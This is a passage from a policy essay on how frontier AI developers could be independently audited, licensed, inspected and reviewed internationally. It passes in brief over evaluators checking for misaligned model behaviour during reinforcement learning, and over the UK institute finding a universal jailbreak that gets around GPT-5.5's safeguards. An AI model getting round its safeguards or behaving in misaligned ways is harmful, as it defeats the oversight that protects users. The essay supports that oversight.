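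| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks, with no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |

The terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to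 other employees.

Still, some of the terms are useful. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will also give the committee its full, unredacted findings. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Readers will therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which they can't learn from the public scorecards.

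The larger gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, an omission thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Even if all four finished with excellent reports, the public would not know whether OpenAI had kept the promises it made at Seoul.

METR came closer to that question at Anthropic, in work that began before the pledges and that Anthropic treats as separate from them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been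 crossed.

Readers cannot easily check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details would help others speed up their own research, increasing the risks that worried METR. He may be right, but the company was deciding how much of the case against its own judgement to publish. A public body that received the full report could test the evidence without publishing it.

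### Private auditors with a public licence

Under a licensing system, private auditors would still review developers, but a public body would decide which auditors are competent and could withdraw a bad auditor's licence. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, proposed a version of this in *Regulatory Markets*. In their version, the government would set the outcomes it wants and require developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Supporters expect private firms to pay better salaries than the state, try different methods and adapt faster than legislation.

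Amodei has also called for compulsory outside checks. According to The Decoder, he proposed in a June 2026 essay that qualified third parties should test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other dangers. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the American aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

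A licence would mean little without agreement on how thorough an audit should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and many co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should work even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. The level describes how much confidence an audit can support, whatever its result. If one company passed at AAL-1 and another at AAL-3, readers would know that the second had been audited more thoroughly.

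A published level would also show how deep each audit under the White House accord went. But it would not set what the company has to achieve, so Fen could get very reliable confirmation that it follows an undemanding framework.

AVERI's paper has an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggest how much payment can matter. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported plants as just below the legal limit when they were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which auditors for a random group of plants were assigned by chance, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report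 that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

A public body could do the same for AI by collecting a fee from every large developer and choosing the auditor itself. The results might be weaker because two experts may honestly disagree about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, whereas a second inspector can check the first one's work by measuring the same chimney. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assigning auditors would achieve without the repeat measurements.

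Finding enough auditors may be less difficult than it seems. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or 24 person-months. Reviewing each of the 20 Seoul signatories on that scale every year would take 480 person-months, or 40 full-time reviewers. A full compliance review would need more, because Apollo is examining only one kind of risk. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, which would reduce the supply. But even several times 40 is fewer than the roughly 305 permanent employees of the nuclear operators' institute.

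### Government inspectors

The strongest argument for government inspectors is that they do not need a company's permission. If the law allows it, an inspector can demand records a company would rather keep private, question employees under legal protection and stop a release. The company does not pay the inspector or choose the questions. An inspector with security clearance can also use intelligence that no private auditor may see, such as evidence that a foreign state is trying to steal a developer's model weights.

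Britain's government experts have the skill to test AI models but not the power to insist on further tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards in general, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test whether the final version worked. A bank examiner could have insisted on another test.

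Critics doubt that governments can hire people whom developers would pay many times more. The British institute has partly answered this by recruiting researchers whom the companies rely on, and a levy on developers could fund higher salaries. Inspectors also do not need to know how to build a frontier model to find a breach, since checking, for example, whether a test finished before a release mostly takes access and patience.

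For any reviewer, predicting what a model will do is much harder than checking that a company ran a test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. In a compliance review, inspectors can reliably report that a company ran the test it promised even when nobody knows how much the test proves, so they would have to report those two findings separately.

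A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals, or that uses their models in its armed forces, may also not want to hear that they broke a safety commitment. Or it could use inspections to punish a company it dislikes. An independent agency that has its own income and publishes its decisions would be harder to misuse, but politicians can replace its leaders or cut its budget. Its foreign counterparts might notice such pressure and be freer than the agency to criticise it.

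Reviewing foreign developers would also be difficult. Chinese and American companies would be reluctant to let inspectors from the other country examine their unreleased models, since they might suspect the inspectors of passing secrets to competitors or intelligence services.

### Reviewing the examiners

Under a two-level system, national bodies would examine companies, and an international group would check whether those bodies do it well. The group could judge an examiner mainly by its powers, staff and past decisions, so the companies' most valuable secrets would stay in their own countries. Countries would also know whether they could trust each other's findings. This may be the most intrusive arrangement that governments would accept if they will not admit foreign inspectors to their leading companies.

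*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether their oversight of AI met international standards. Its models include ICAO, the UN aviation agency, and the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews how countries fight money laundering. In a *Foreign Affairs* article the same year, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind and Inflection AI, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board.

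In a review, the group's members might first agree on what a national body needs to examine AI developers, such as the power to demand records, enough technical staff, protection from political interference and a rule on when to act. The national body would then assess itself. A visiting team would read the law, interview officials and developers, and study a sample of old cases with the companies' names removed. If the body had found a developer selling a model without its main safeguard, the team would ask how many days the body took to act. The group would publish a grade for the national body and leave any judgement on the company to that body.

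Reviewing the reviewers would resemble the IMF and World Bank assessments of bank supervisors more than the Basel Committee's grades for written rules. The difference matters for AI because many countries could copy a good law long before they had anyone able to enforce it.

The first obstacle is that few countries have a body for other countries to review. The 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments are headquartered in six countries.

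| Home country | Signatories | Is there a body to review? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Only in some states. The federal testing institute has no power over companies. |
| China | MiniMax, Zhipu.ai, 01.ai | Yes. The Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments of public AI services, with a strong emphasis on political content. |
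| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | Yes. The science ministry can investigate companies under a law in force since January 2026, but the fines are small. |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | No authority with a published mandate to examine frontier developers |
| France | Mistral AI | Yes. The European Commission enforces the AI Act through its AI Office. |
| Canada | Cohere | No. Its AI Safety Institute does research and has no regulatory powers. |

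Six of the 20 companies therefore have a national or EU authority with legal powers over AI, and only the European Commission's powers were designed for severe risks from the most capable models. The 11 American companies are the main problem. An international team could review the authorities in California, New York and Illinois, but the federal government would represent the United States in most international bodies. Britain has a skilled institute, but it has no powers, and none of the signatories has its headquarters in the country, although Google DeepMind is based there.

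The testing institutes could still form the core of an international group. The American and British institutes have worked together since 2024 with the aim of developing a common approach to testing, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. They later joined an international network that also includes the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea, but not China or the United Arab Emirates. The network's members could agree on what a competent examination looks like before most of them have the power to carry one out.

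Powerful countries might ignore a bad grade, as the EU and the United States largely did in banking. The international group could make grades matter more by using them to decide whether other members repeat the home country's examinations. Members would accept the home examiner's findings about Tarn if it had a good grade, but if the grade was poor, each could examine Tarn itself before allowing it to sell its models in that member's market. Tarn would then have a commercial reason to want a competent examiner at home rather than lobby for a weak one.

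Speed is a more difficult problem. A Basel assessment takes about a year, and a developer can release several models in that time. The international group could work at that pace because it would be reviewing institutions, which change more slowly than models. The national examiners would have to keep up with the releases, so they would need to be inside the companies all year, as the embedded evaluators are supposed to be.

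### Developers with no examiner at home

Bank regulators had to deal with a similar gap after they closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) for massive fraud in 1991. BCCI's holding company was in Luxembourg, but it did most of its business elsewhere, and no authority supervised the whole group. Congress then passed a law that generally requires foreign banks to have comprehensive supervision at home before opening a branch in the United States. The Basel Committee adopted similar minimum standards in 1992. Banks from countries with poor supervision could still operate, but they had trouble expanding abroad.

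Similarly, a country where an AI developer sells its models could examine it instead. The EU can already do this because its AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models there. Cohere or G42 could also volunteer to be examined by another member's authority. If a company refused both, the international group could list it as "not examined", a counterpart to the Basel Committee's default grade.

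Trager and colleagues would go further by having members ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. Members could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. There is some precedent for such conditions. American officials attached security and reporting requirements when they approved the sale of advanced chips to G42 in November 2025. In auditing, the threat of removing Chinese companies from American stock exchanges helped the PCAOB gain access to their auditors in 2022.

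Such measures work only against a developer that needs foreign customers or foreign chips. They would do little about a company that releases its model weights for anyone to download, since border controls cannot stop a file that is already on thousands of computers. Members could forbid their own businesses to use an unexamined model, but criminals would not obey the ban. The measures could also be unfair to smaller countries, which would have to pay for an examiner or send their companies abroad for review. A shared regional authority would reduce the cost, as the AI Office does for the EU's 27 member states.
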